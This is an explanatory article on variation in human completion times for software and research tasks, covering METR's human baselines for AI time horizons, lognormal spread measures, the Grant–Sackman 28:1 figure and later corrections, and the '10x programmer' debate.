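# How much skilled people differ in the time they take on the same software or research task

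## Completion times and the measures used to describe their spread

Competent professionals doing the same software or research task often differ in completion time by a factor of two or three. They sometimes differ by a factor of ten, usually because one or two runs take much longer than the others. Researchers have timed programmers since the 1960s, at first to compare ways of working. Completion times are now also used to test AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by itself, with tools such as a command line. Evaluators often describe how demanding a task an agent can manage by how long the same task takes a person. When people's times differ by a factor of three, evaluators have to choose which time to use.

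### Task, environment, clock and rule for success

A completion time is the working time from the start of a task to an accepted solution. It is hard to interpret without knowing what the task is, where people work on it, when the clock runs and what counts as a solution. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI agents can do, uses much the same setup for most of its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task as written instructions, some starter files (code, data, documentation) and a function that scores the result automatically. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the person reads the same instructions as the agent and works over a remote connection in the same kind of software container. The person may search the web but usually may not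 ask an AI assistant for help. One such timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person who makes it is called a baseliner.

Many tasks have a right answer. For those with a sliding score, METR sets a threshold and shows it to the baseliner, so that "finished" means the same thing for everybody. Older experiments were often less strict. In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) pooled work times from 61 programming experiments or parts of experiments, and warned that in most of them some participants had saved time by doing lower-quality work. Without a firm rule for success, part of the spread in completion times reflects differences in quality rather than speed.

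Completion times depend partly on when the clock starts and stops. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The ordinary set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. METR therefore timed its shortest tasks in a separate web application, where the clock starts after the general instructions and stops when the person picks a response.

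### One number per task

Evaluators then reduce the times to a single figure for each task. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. METR combines the successful attempts into one "human time". For the 29% of tasks without usable measurements, it uses an expert's estimate. Measured times are less common for long tasks. When METR (2026) released this version of the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

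*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 tasks for agents that operate a computer, bases its human times on estimates from two annotators, who each pick a range such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". It averages the midpoints of the two ranges on a log scale to get the expected time for the task. If one annotator picked "10–30 min" and the other picked "2–5 hours", the expected time would be about 65 minutes, which is outside both ranges.

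METR's best-known statistic, the time horizon, depends on these labels. It is the length of task, in human time, at which an agent succeeds half the time, and the calculation treats the human times as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated pace of AI progress changed by less than 10% in every variation.

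METR leaves out failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that taking them into account would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Knowledge of the codebase also matters. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a repository's own maintainers to fix the same issues.

### Five people, one task

In an invented example, five professionals successfully complete the same task in 20, 35, 50, 90 and 240 minutes, so the task has no single completion time.

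The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by the number of people, is 435 / 5 = 87 minutes. It doesn't describe a typical person's time well, because one very slow run raised it and three of the five people needed 50 minutes or less. The median, or middle value, is 50 minutes. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n times, which here is the fifth root of 756,000,000, or about 60 minutes. The fastest person took 20 minutes.

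The task can be described as taking 20, 50, 60 or 87 minutes, and none of these figures is a measurement error. The highest is more than four times the lowest. The slowest person took 12 times as long as the fastest, a ratio that on its own would suggest more variation in the group than the three middle times do.

### Why ratios, and what σ measures

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, works badly on raw times. In the example it is 89 minutes, so the mean plus or minus one standard deviation gives a range of −2 to 176 minutes, which includes impossible negative times. Prechelt points out that this happens because a person can take arbitrarily long over a task but cannot take less than zero time. Such distributions are right-skewed, meaning they have a long tail of large values.

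Differences in minutes also can't be compared directly across tasks of different lengths. Someone who takes 40 minutes on a task that a colleague finishes in 20 is 20 minutes slower, and someone who takes eight hours on a task that a colleague finishes in four is 240 minutes slower, but both take twice as long as their colleague. For most purposes, this ratio is more useful than the difference in minutes.

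Logarithms turn factors into differences. The natural logarithms of the five times are 3.00, 3.56, 3.91, 4.50 and 5.48. Their ordinary average is 4.09, and converting that back (e to the power 4.09) gives 60 minutes again, so the geometric mean is just the arithmetic mean taken on a log scale. The standard deviation of the logarithms is the quantity written σ:

σ = √[ Σ (ln tᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) ]

Here tᵢ is the time of person i, m is the average of the logarithms and n is the number of people. For the five times, σ is 0.95. It has no unit and converts to a factor of exp(0.95), or about 2.6, so one standard deviation means 2.6 times slower or faster than the geometric mean. The resulting range of 23 to 154 minutes includes the three middle times and stays above zero.

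If the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution, the times themselves follow a lognormal distribution. This distribution is skewed in minutes but symmetric in ratios, so as many people take more than twice the median as take less than half of it. Its median and geometric mean are equal, though they can differ in a sample of five, as the 50 and 60 above do. Kwa and colleagues describe the times of METR's baseliners as roughly lognormal. The description can only be rough, because four or so attempts at a task are too few to show the shape of the distribution.

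### From σ to percentiles and back

The lognormal assumption is useful because σ then fixes every other measure of spread. On a bell curve the 75th percentile, the value that three quarters of the group fall below, lies 0.674 standard deviations above the middle, and the 25th percentile lies equally far below. In logarithms they are therefore 1.35σ apart, and a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. The same reasoning, with different points on the curve, gives three conversions:

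- the 75th percentile divided by the 25th is exp(1.35σ);
- the 87.5th percentile divided by the 12.5th is exp(2.30σ);
- 80% of the times lie within a factor of exp(1.28σ) of the median, in one direction or the other.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) treated the time of each successful attempt as the task's true length multiplied by lognormal noise, and estimated σ at 0.78. The last measure above then gives exp(1.28 × 0.78) = 2.7, and METR's summary is that 80% of attempts fall within about a factor of 3. For tasks whose length was estimated, METR used a σ of 1.05, for which the formula gives 3.8 and METR's summary is a factor of 4.

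The percentile ratios in the first two conversions come from Prechelt, who wanted a measure of the differences between programmers that one very slow person could not distort. The slow/fast ratio is the median time of the slower half of a group divided by the median time of the faster half. It shows how many times longer the typical slow person took than the typical fast one. The two medians are the 75th and 25th percentiles of the whole group. Prechelt also used a version that compares the slowest quarter with the fastest quarter, which is the ratio of the 87.5th percentile to the 12.5th. Only the conversion of these ratios to σ requires the lognormal assumption.

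In the invented example, the most common convention counts the middle person in both halves. This puts the 25th and 75th percentiles at 35 and 90 minutes, so the slow/fast ratio for halves is 2.6. Leaving that person out of both halves changes the medians to 27.5 and 165 minutes and the ratio to 6. A slow/fast ratio from five people is therefore close to worthless. Prechelt notes that the ratio for quarters depends directly on the fastest and slowest person unless the group has at least nine people, which is more than METR usually has on a task. For small groups, it makes more sense to estimate σ from many tasks at once and convert it to a slow/fast ratio.

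The ratio of slowest to fastest has a different defect. It grows with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. The table gives the conversions for a few values of σ, and its last two columns show the typical ratio of slowest to fastest in groups of 5 and 50 people whose times are lognormally distributed.

| σ | 75th ÷ 25th percentile | 87.5th ÷ 12.5th percentile | 80% of times within a factor of | Slowest ÷ fastest of 5 | Slowest ÷ fastest of 50 |
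|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.78 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 33 |
| 1.0 | 3.9 | 10 | 3.6 | 10 | 90 |

With METR's σ of 0.78, the slowest of five people typically takes 6 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of fifty takes 33 times as long, even though both groups are equally varied. A large ratio of slowest to fastest may therefore be due only to the size of the group. The table can also be used to find σ from a ratio. For example, a slow/fast ratio of 2 between halves corresponds to a σ of about 0.5.

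### Spread across people and spread across tasks

The lengths of different tasks in a test suite vary far more than different people's times on one task. In examples from Kwa and colleagues, picking out the shell script from four file names takes 3 seconds, while rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs fast on a graphics processor takes 8 hours, or 9,600 times as long. METR (2026), in a January note on the limitations of its method, puts the range of task lengths at roughly a factor of 10,000, whereas most people come within a factor of 3 of the typical time on any one task.

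The two spreads also have different causes. Task lengths vary because the designers chose to write some short tasks and some long ones. If they added fifty more tiny tasks, the distribution of lengths would change without anyone working faster or slower.

A histogram of all the times in such a dataset is therefore almost useless for measuring how much people differ. On a log scale, the variances (squared standard deviations) due to task length and to differences between people add up, provided the two are independent. Task lengths spread evenly on that scale over a factor of 10,000 have a standard deviation of 2.66. Adding differences between people with a σ of 0.78 raises the total to 2.77. If people differed twice as much, with a σ of 1.56, the total would be 3.08, and few readers would notice the increase in a histogram.

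To isolate the differences between people, an analyst has to compare each time with other times on the same task. This means dividing each time by the task's geometric mean, then pooling the ratios from all the tasks. METR got its 0.78 in essentially this way, from the tasks with more than one successful attempt. Pooling assumes that σ is the same for a five-minute fix as for a full day's project. METR saw no clear sign that σ varies with task length, but it had so few baselines on the longest tasks that a difference there would be hard to see.

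## Early experiments on differences between programmers

The best-known figure for how much programmers differ, 28:1, comes from a mid-1960s experiment designed to compare two ways of using a computer. Later authors recalculated it as 14:1, 9.5:1 or 5:1. Prechelt collected completion times from many more experiments and found that the typical slow programmer took only about twice as long as the typical fast one. These figures differ partly because they compare different people.

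### The Grant and Sackman experiment

In the 1960s many programmers worked offline (in batch), handing in a job and often waiting hours for the result. Time-sharing systems let several people work online on one computer at once, using teletypes, and gave almost instant responses, but they were more expensive. The System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, California, ran two experiments for the US Defense Department to find out whether working online saved programmers time. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) describes them as the first known studies of programmers doing standard tasks under controlled conditions. *An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance Under On-Line and Off-Line Conditions* (Grant and Sackman, 1967) reports the larger experiment.

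Twelve professionals with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs. The Algebra program had to read equations typed at a teletype, compute the unknown value and check the input for certain errors. The Maze program had to find the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Six people debugged Algebra online and Maze offline, and the other six did the reverse. To simulate offline work, programmers handed a written request to the staff and got the result two hours later.

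Debugging time ran from when a program compiled without serious format errors until it processed a standard set of test inputs correctly. Staff observed the programmers and compared their own records with the programmers' daily logs. The recorded time included waiting for results, so ten extra offline test runs could add twenty hours to a programmer's total.

Online debugging was faster on average than offline debugging, taking 34.5 hours rather than 50.2 for Algebra and 4.0 rather than 12.3 for Maze. But the standard deviations were about as large as the means, and Sackman and colleagues thought the differences between individuals were perhaps their most important practical finding. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest took 6, which is the famous 28:1 ratio. For Maze, the extremes were 26 hours and 1 hour. Coding time varied by 16:1 for Algebra and 25:1 for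 Maze.

Most of this spread came from slow programmers. Sackman and colleagues wrote that one poor performer could use up as much time as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and they hoped that tests would detect such people before they cost their employers too much. But in their second experiment, with nine trainees, neither grades in the company's training course nor scores on a test of programming knowledge predicted the trainees' performance. The researchers also warned that both studies were exploratory and that nobody knew how representative the tasks were.

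### Corrections to the 28:1 ratio

The first criticism appeared in the same issue of the journal as Grant and Sackman's paper. Lampson, in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, objected that the small sample and large standard deviations made the actual numbers unreliable. His main complaint was that the researchers had not considered how to interpret the hours. On the company's computer, changing one line of a program required recompiling all of it, which took about 10 minutes. On a better interactive system, the same change took about 10 seconds.

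Lampson was mostly concerned with comparing online and offline work, but his point also applies to comparing people. If every correction takes 10 minutes, a programmer who needs forty corrections loses most of a working day to recompiling, and one who needs five loses less than an hour. If each correction takes 10 seconds, the two hardly differ in the time they lose. Slow machines may therefore account for part of the ratio. Lampson did not doubt that programmers' abilities varied widely. He remarked that every supervisor already knew the value of reassigning low performers, but that there were too few high performers to replace them.

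The 28:1 ratio went largely unchallenged for more than a decade. Most people read the 1968 journal version by Sackman and colleagues, which listed only the best and worst score on each measure. In 1981 Dickey went back to the full data for *Programmer Variability*. The programmer who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, the computer's own low-level instructions. The one who took 6 hours had worked online in JTS, a high-level language related to ALGOL. The ratio therefore reflected differences in language and in how they used the computer, as well as the difference between the two people.

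Dickey then looked only at the eight programmers who had known JTS before the experiment. One of them, with three years' experience, took about five times as long to debug as six of the other seven, and Dickey concluded that differences between programmers accounted for a range of only 5:1. This figure also depends heavily on one slow programmer. Dickey had no room for an error analysis, and eight people would have been too few for a precise one.

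When Prechelt compared only people who had debugged the same program in the same condition, the largest ratio fell from 28:1 to 14:1. Also leaving out the machine-language programmers, two of whom had the longest times of all, brought it down to 9.5:1. Prechelt admitted that choosing a low-level language could count as part of a programmer's skill, but he thought most programmers would regard the same assignment in machine language as a different task. He also accepted that even 9.5:1 justified calling the difference between the extremes an "order of magnitude".

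Prechelt's text gives 28:1 as the ratio for debugging Maze, but in the original results and his own table the ratio is 26:1 for Maze and 28:1 for Algebra. Prechelt and Dickey also use different but compatible counts of how many of the twelve programmers lacked the high-level language, JTS. Prechelt counts the three who wrote in machine language. Dickey's count comes to four because it includes one of the nine JTS users, who had learned the language for the experiment. Dickey identifies this late learner as subject 2 but later describes programmer 2 as the best of the eight who already knew the language, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

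### Group size and the slowest-to-fastest ratio

Prechelt's recalculation covers writing the code as well as debugging it. For the last three rows of the table, he split the twelve people into the two groups of six and gave the figure for whichever group varied more.

| | Coding Algebra | Coding Maze | Debugging Algebra | Debugging Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest ÷ fastest, all 12 | 16 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
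| Slowest ÷ fastest, one group of 6 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Slowest quarter ÷ fastest quarter | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Slower half ÷ faster half | 3.7 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Prechelt attributed the drop between the first and second rows to the difference between online and offline work. That can't be the whole explanation, because all twelve programmers wrote their code offline, however they later debugged it, but the ratio for coding Maze also fell by half when he split the group.

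Much of the drop probably comes from the smaller number of people, because an extra person can raise the ratio of slowest to fastest but never lower it. If completion times are lognormal with a σ of 1, the slowest of six people typically takes 13 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of twelve takes 26 times as long. Going from twelve people to six would therefore produce almost exactly the change in three of the four columns, even with no difference between the two conditions.

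The ratio also depends only on the slowest and fastest times. The fastest person debugged Maze in one hour. If that person had taken half an hour longer, the ratio would have been 17:1 instead of 26:1.

Prechelt's slow/fast ratios compare fixed percentiles instead. A larger sample makes these ratios more precise but does not tend to increase them. With only six people, the ratio between the slowest and fastest quarters still depends on the slowest and fastest person, so the third row of the table is less reliable than it looks.

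### Prechelt's larger dataset

More than thirty years after the experiment, Prechelt found that people were still citing results from the same twelve programmers. He therefore collected completion times from his own research group's experiments, published tables and researchers he emailed. This gave him 1,491 times from 614 people on 61 tasks. He included only groups of at least five people who had all done the same task under roughly the same conditions. The groups had 11 members on average.

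In this dataset the extremes of the Grant and Sackman experiment are unusual. The slowest person in a group rarely took more than 10 times as long as the fastest, except when the task was to write a program. The slowest quarter typically took 2 to 3 times as long as the fastest quarter, and seldom more than 4 times as long. The slower half took about twice as long as the faster half. The standard deviation was typically about half the mean.

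The distributions also had the long right tail that Sackman and colleagues had noticed. Prechelt measured it by skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive when the long tail is on the right. To get enough data, he divided each time by the average of its group and pooled the results by type of task. The skewness was typically between 1 and 2. It was 1.25 for maintenance (understanding and changing an existing program) and 1.95 for testing and debugging.

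These figures agree surprisingly well. A lognormal distribution whose standard deviation is half its mean has a σ of 0.47, a slow/fast ratio of 1.9 for halves and 3.0 for quarters, and a skewness of 1.6. A single σ of a little under 0.5 therefore reproduces most of what Prechelt found, at least for a typical group. METR's estimate for its baseliners is larger, at 0.78.

#### Differences between types of task

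The spread in times differed greatly between types of task. It was widest for writing programs, followed by testing and debugging, and narrower for maintenance tasks and questions about existing code. In two programming groups and one debugging group, the slowest quarter took more than 10 times as long as the fastest quarter. None of these groups came from the Grant and Sackman experiment, whose groups were too small for Prechelt to include in this comparison. Very large differences were rare in his dataset, but they were not limited to the 1960s.

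One possible reason is that people choose different methods. Prechelt noticed that a few distributions of work times seemed to have two peaks and suggested that each peak might come from a different way of solving the task. This evidence is weak, since samples of a few dozen people can show two peaks by chance. Writing a program from scratch presumably leaves more choice of method than answering a question about existing code.

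Code reviews, in which people read a program or document to find defects, had the smallest spread in working times and no clear right tail. A reviewer can stop at almost any moment, so Prechelt thought that differences in ability showed up mainly in how many defects people found. In some of the experiments the organisers had recommended a reading speed, which may also have reduced the spread.

Prechelt compared each group's slow/fast ratio with its average time, which ranged from minutes to many hours, and found that the ratio did not rise with longer tasks. If anything, it seemed to fall. His longest tasks were still far shorter than the 170 hours one person had spent on the Algebra task.

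#### Students, unfinished work and self-recorded times

Most people in the later experiments were computer science students of the 1980s and 1990s with similar training, while the programmers of the 1960s had much more varied backgrounds. Prechelt thought this might partly explain the larger spread in the Grant and Sackman data, and he warned that his own figures might understate the differences in ordinary workplaces. People who work in the same room may also hurry when they see others finish.

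The lower-quality work in most of these experiments could widen or narrow the spread in times. Someone who hands in a poor solution early looks faster than they are, which widens the spread, while a struggling participant who stops early narrows it. Many participants recorded their own times, often to the nearest five minutes, and some experimenters may have imposed a time limit without reporting it.

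The choice of method usually mattered much less than who was doing the task. This comparison is less sensitive to the problems above, because the same people and the same rules are on both sides of it. Most of the experiments compared two methods or tools, and Prechelt calculated how much the average times differed between them. After he removed the part due to chance, the median difference was 14%. Grant and Sackman had found the same pattern in their comparison of online and offline work.

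### DeMarco and Lister, and Curtis

In 1984, Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister had 166 professional developers from 35 organisations solve the same programming task at their normal workplaces, with the usual interruptions. According to Prechelt, the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. This is close to his own figure of about 2, which makes it less likely that his figure is low merely because so many of his subjects were students.

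McConnell's *Origins of 10X* reports that, in the same study, the best and worst of the developers who finished differed by a factor of 5.6, and about 10% did not finish. That factor is lower than a ratio of 1.9 between the slower and faster halves would suggest. Among 150 people with lognormal times and that ratio between halves, the slowest would typically take about 12 times as long as the fastest. The absence of those who did not finish may explain much of the gap. If they would have been the slowest, the expected ratio among the rest falls to about 7.

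McConnell argues that the developers who never finished make the difference between best and worst "essentially infinite". That is true of the slowest-to-fastest ratio, which is another reason to avoid that measure. A ratio between halves can include people who never finish if they are less than a quarter of the group, because it uses only the 75th-percentile time from the slower half.

A larger round of the same contest, the Coding War Games, had more than 600 developers from 92 companies. Farnam Street's *increasing the productivity of computer programmers and engineers* (2012) quotes Susan Cain's book *Quiet*, which gives a ratio of 10:1 between best and worst. With four times as many people and the same σ, one would expect the ratio to grow by about half, so the rise from 5.6 to 10 does not necessarily mean that these developers varied more.

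Bill Curtis, a researcher on the psychology of programming, repeated the old figure in 1980 as 25–30:1. In *Substantiating programmer variability*, published alongside Dickey's letter, Curtis (1981) accepted the criticism but concluded from a different dataset that it seemed justified to speak of differences of an order of magnitude. Laurent Bossavit, a critic of McConnell, says that there were 60 participants and that the task was debugging. Prechelt's dataset contains two groups of 27 from Curtis, both with a long right tail.

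The slowest person in a group can take 10 times as long as the fastest even when the spread across the group is fairly modest. If times are lognormal with a σ of 0.58, the slowest of 27 people will typically take 10 times as long as the fastest, but the slower half will take only 2.2 times as long as the faster half. So Curtis could be right about the order of magnitude while Prechelt's much smaller number still describes most of the people in his groups.

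### The "10x programmer"

The 10:1 figure goes back at least to Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a classic book on managing software projects. Brooks wrote that the ratios between best and worst in Sackman's group averaged about 10:1 for productivity, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The “10x engineer”*. Dickey traced the more extreme 28:1 figure from a 1968 NATO conference on software engineering to the trade press and then to textbooks. He thought that much of the common belief that productivity is unpredictable came from this one experiment.

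Steve McConnell, author of the programming handbook *Code Complete*, disagrees in *What Does 10x Mean?*, where he calls the tenfold difference one of the most replicated results in software engineering research. He acknowledges that the original experiment, which reported the 28:1 ratio, mixed programming languages, but maintains that a difference of more than tenfold remains after accounting for this. Prechelt's corrected ratio of 9.5:1 is slightly lower, but still roughly tenfold.

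McConnell then cites later studies of hundreds of professionals, with ratios from about 5:1 to 25:1. The studies used different methods and covered different kinds of work, so a flaw in any one would not explain the whole pattern. Some of the data come from real projects, where people face interruptions and unfamiliar code. The published ratios from laboratory experiments may also be too low, because the slowest people can be missing from the results, as they were in DeMarco and Lister's contest.

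His evidence about teams could support an even stronger argument. In Cocomo, a model for estimating the cost of software projects, programmer capability accounts for a factor of 4.18 between teams. If fast and slow people were mixed at random, their differences would partly cancel out within each team, so a factor of 4 between teams would imply a larger one between individuals. But companies don't mix people at random, and good programmers may well end up on the same teams.

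Few of the studies timed different people on the same task, which is the main weakness of this case. Two of them, with ratios of 8.8 and 21.6, use the same dataset from real projects, so they are not independent. On a real project, someone who works on a difficult part can look unproductive beside a colleague with an easy one. Guzdial, in *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?*, reports Bossavit's objection that one study measured time to completion and another measured lines of code. A programmer who solves a problem in fewer lines may finish sooner but score lower on lines of code.

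Guzdial, who researches how people learn computing, adds that none of the cited studies controlled for expertise or training. Programmers in the original experiment differed in experience. The slow programmer in Dickey's group of eight had three years' experience, and the best had eleven. McConnell nevertheless describes the tenfold difference as one between programmers with the same levels of experience. The finding may still hold for people with equal experience, but the 1960s data can't show it.

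McConnell also wrote that he had not seen any study that contradicted the tenfold claim. Prechelt's 1999 analysis contradicts it for most types of task, since ratios above 10 were rare even between the slowest and fastest person in a group. The analysis gives the claim some support when the task is writing programs, which is the kind of work people usually have in mind when they talk about a 10x programmer.

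### Claims that survive the corrections

Whether the tenfold claim is true depends largely on which people are compared. In a group of 100 people whose times are lognormal with a σ of 0.47, the value that fits Prechelt's typical group, the slowest person will typically take about 11 times as long as the fastest, and the slower half will take 1.9 times as long as the faster half. A tenfold difference between best and worst is therefore ordinary in a group this size, but it gives a poor idea of how much two randomly chosen colleagues are likely to differ.

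The popular version of the claim, which compares the best programmers with average ones, is much harder to defend. With a σ of 0.47, only about one person in two million would be ten times as fast as the median. With METR's 0.78 it would be about one in 600, and with a σ of 1, roughly the level of the Grant and Sackman data, about one in 100. The exact odds are unreliable because they depend on the far end of the bell curve, where no experiment has enough people to check it. Still, a programmer ten times as fast as the average would be rare in most of these experiments, and one ten times as slow is easier to find because the tail is on the slow side.

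Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* discusses a later experiment by Prechelt, in which people solved one problem in a programming language of their choice. The times ranged from 0.6 to 63 hours, a ratio of 105:1. Among those who used Java the ratio was 17:1, and between the 75th and the 25th percentile it was only 2.55. The 90th percentile was 3.7 times the median, which means that a slow programmer took almost four times as long as an average one. Third Bit wrongly concludes from this that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, but the figure does not measure how much faster the good ones were.

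Guzdial quotes a Google vice president, Alan Eustace, as saying that a top engineer was worth at least 300 times as much as an average one. Guzdial doesn't read this as a claim about speed, because such an engineer may be valuable to an employer for choosing what to build. Completion times for a fixed task therefore can't test the claim.

The early experiments also can't show that the same people are always slow. Sackman and colleagues saw no point in having anyone write and debug the same program twice, and it was hard to find two different programs of equal difficulty. A time of 170 hours could come from a weak programmer or a good one who spent two weeks on the wrong idea. More recent work by Bill Nichols at Carnegie Mellon University, summarised in SEI Podcasts (2020), challenges the belief that some programmers are inherently far more productive than others.

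## Why times for the same task differ: task, person and occasion

A developer who takes four hours on a task that a colleague finishes in one may be a slower worker, or may have lost three hours to a misleading error message. The gap will probably recur on the next task if the developer is slower, but probably not if the error message caused it. To separate such causes, researchers split the logarithm of each completion time into three parts.

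### The model

ln t = task + person + occasion

The task term is the group's average log time on the task. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the group's times, so a task that typically takes 60 minutes has a task term of ln 60, or about 4.09.

The person term is how far someone's log times lie above or below the average across all tasks of this kind. A person term of 0.3 multiplies all of a person's times by exp(0.3), or 1.35, so they typically need 81 minutes for the one-hour task and 10.8 hours for an eight-hour one.

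The occasion term covers everything the task and person terms don't, such as a bad night's sleep, a lucky first guess or an hour spent in the wrong file. It averages zero and takes a new value on every attempt.

The occasion term includes luck, but also the effect of how well a particular person suits a particular task, because the model has no separate term for that. If a task needs a database that one developer happens to know well, that developer will be fast on this task and no faster than usual on the next.

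Wim van der Linden, a specialist in educational testing, proposed a lognormal model of this kind in 2006 for the time test takers spend on each question. His version subtracts the person term, which is speed, and allows the occasion term to vary more on some questions than on others.

If the person and occasion terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of log times on one task:

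σ² = σ²(person) + σ²(occasion)

Suppose σ is 0.6 and half the variance is due to the person. The total variance is 0.36, the person's share is 0.18, and the square root of 0.18 is 0.42. Someone one standard deviation faster than average is faster than about 84% of the group and works exp(0.42) = 1.53 times as fast as an average person. This person's typical time on the one-hour task is 39 minutes. Halving σ instead of the variance would understate the ratio at 1.35, and treating the whole spread as differences between people would overstate it at 1.82.

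The occasion term also has a standard deviation of 0.42 here, so about two thirds of this person's times on one-hour tasks will fall between 26 and 60 minutes. On a single task, this person will finish faster than an average colleague about 76% of the time. Over ten tasks, this person's average log time will be lower than the colleague's about 99% of the time.

### Why slow runs form a long tail

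Adding terms to a log time is the same as multiplying the time by factors. Suppose three things matter on the one-hour task: whether people know the tool, whether they choose a good approach and how well they concentrate. Each is equally likely to multiply or divide the time by 1.5. Of the eight combinations, one gives 18 minutes, three give 40, three give 90 and one gives 203. The slowest time is 143 minutes above the hour, while the fastest is only 42 minutes below it.

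If each factor added or subtracted 20 minutes instead, the possible times would be 0, 40, 80 and 120 minutes. They would be symmetrical, but the fastest person would need no time.

With many independent factors, the log time is a sum of many small terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a normal distribution (a bell curve) if no single term dominates, so the times themselves approach a lognormal distribution.

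In programming, the causes of differences in time plausibly multiply. Someone who doesn't know the tool is slower at every step, so a poor approach that needs twice as many steps adds more time for them than for an expert. Similarly, the time lost to wrong turns is the number of wrong turns multiplied by the time it takes to notice and undo each one, which is why the slow recompiling that Lampson described delayed error-prone programmers most.

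Wrong turns can produce a long tail of slow times even without differences between people. If every attempt at a fix takes equally long and has a 50% chance of working, half the group will need one attempt, a quarter will need two, and one person in 32 will need more than five. This tail is exponential, so very slow runs are somewhat rarer than in a lognormal distribution.

In practice the shortest possible time is above the zero Prechelt mentioned, because even someone who sees the answer at once has to read the task and type the solution. Slow times have no upper limit unless the experimenter sets one.

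### Two approaches and fixed costs

A task that people can solve in two very different ways may not have one typical time. Suppose half the group writes a script and typically takes 30 minutes, while the other half works by hand and typically takes 120, with a σ of 0.4 within each half. The geometric mean is 60 minutes, but only about one person in nine finishes within a factor of 1.25 of that.

On a log scale, the times in this example form two peaks. But two equally common approaches produce separate peaks only if their typical times differ by more than a factor of exp(2σ), where σ is the spread among people using the same approach. This factor is 2.2 for a σ of 0.4 and 3.3 for a σ of 0.6. A task with two approaches can easily look like a task with one approach and a larger σ, so people may have used different approaches in more groups than the few where Prechelt noticed two peaks.

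Steps that take everyone the same time make people look more alike in speed. Suppose everybody needs 5 minutes to read the instructions, and one person then works three times as fast as another. If the remaining work takes them 5 and 15 minutes, their totals are 10 and 20 minutes, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2. If it takes them 100 and 300 minutes, the ratio falls only to 2.9.

This could matter for the shortest tasks used to test AI agents, where Kwa and colleagues found that instructions and submission took up a large part of the time. But the effect depends on everyone needing about the same time to read. If slow workers read as slowly as they work, the ratio stays at 3. Prechelt's slow/fast ratios did not rise with task length, so in his experiments the effect was either small or hidden by something else.

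### Jørgensen's test of the lognormal shape

The argument that causes multiply makes a lognormal shape plausible but does not prove it. Jørgensen (2023), in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, tested it on four data sets in which different developers did the same tasks. The last two columns of the table are averages over the tasks in each set.

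| Data set | People | Tasks | Average time per task | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Slower half ÷ faster half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 professionals from Norwegian companies | 5 changes to a web system | 4–12 hours | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| B | 494 people on a training course | 10 programs in C | 3–7 hours | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| C | 100 professionals from two Eastern European companies | 5 Java tasks | 8–40 minutes | 0.45 | 1.7 |
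| D | 16 professionals from companies in Europe and Asia | 1 small web project | 41 hours | 0.71 | 2.8 |

In sets A, B and D, developers had to correct their work until it was acceptable. In set C, Jørgensen left out unacceptable solutions, which can hide much of the spread in times. Only 15 of the 100 people solved the hardest task in set C, and the standard deviation of their times was 0.15 of the mean, the smallest in the study. A small spread can therefore mean that only similar, highly skilled people solved the task.

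Jørgensen analysed productivity, defined as one divided by the time taken. If times are lognormal, productivity is lognormal too, with the same σ, so both have a long right tail. Suppose an average developer needs 40 hours for a task. Hiring someone half as fast adds 40 hours, while hiring someone twice as fast saves only 20. Over a year of employment, however, the fast developer does a full year's work more than the average developer, while the slow one does only half a year's work less. Jørgensen concludes that a company gains most by avoiding slow people when hiring for one task, and by finding fast ones when filling a permanent post.

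#### Size of the spread

The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the 21 tasks and averaged 0.55. In a lognormal distribution, a coefficient of 0.55 corresponds to a σ of 0.51, close to the 0.47 that fits Prechelt's typical group.

In Jørgensen's data, the faster half was on average 2.27 times as productive as the slower half across all 21 tasks. Jørgensen reports 2.44, which leaves out data set C. This ratio compares the two halves' mean times, whereas Prechelt's slow/fast ratio compares their medians. A lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.51 gives 2.3 for the means and 2.0 for the medians, so the two results agree closely.

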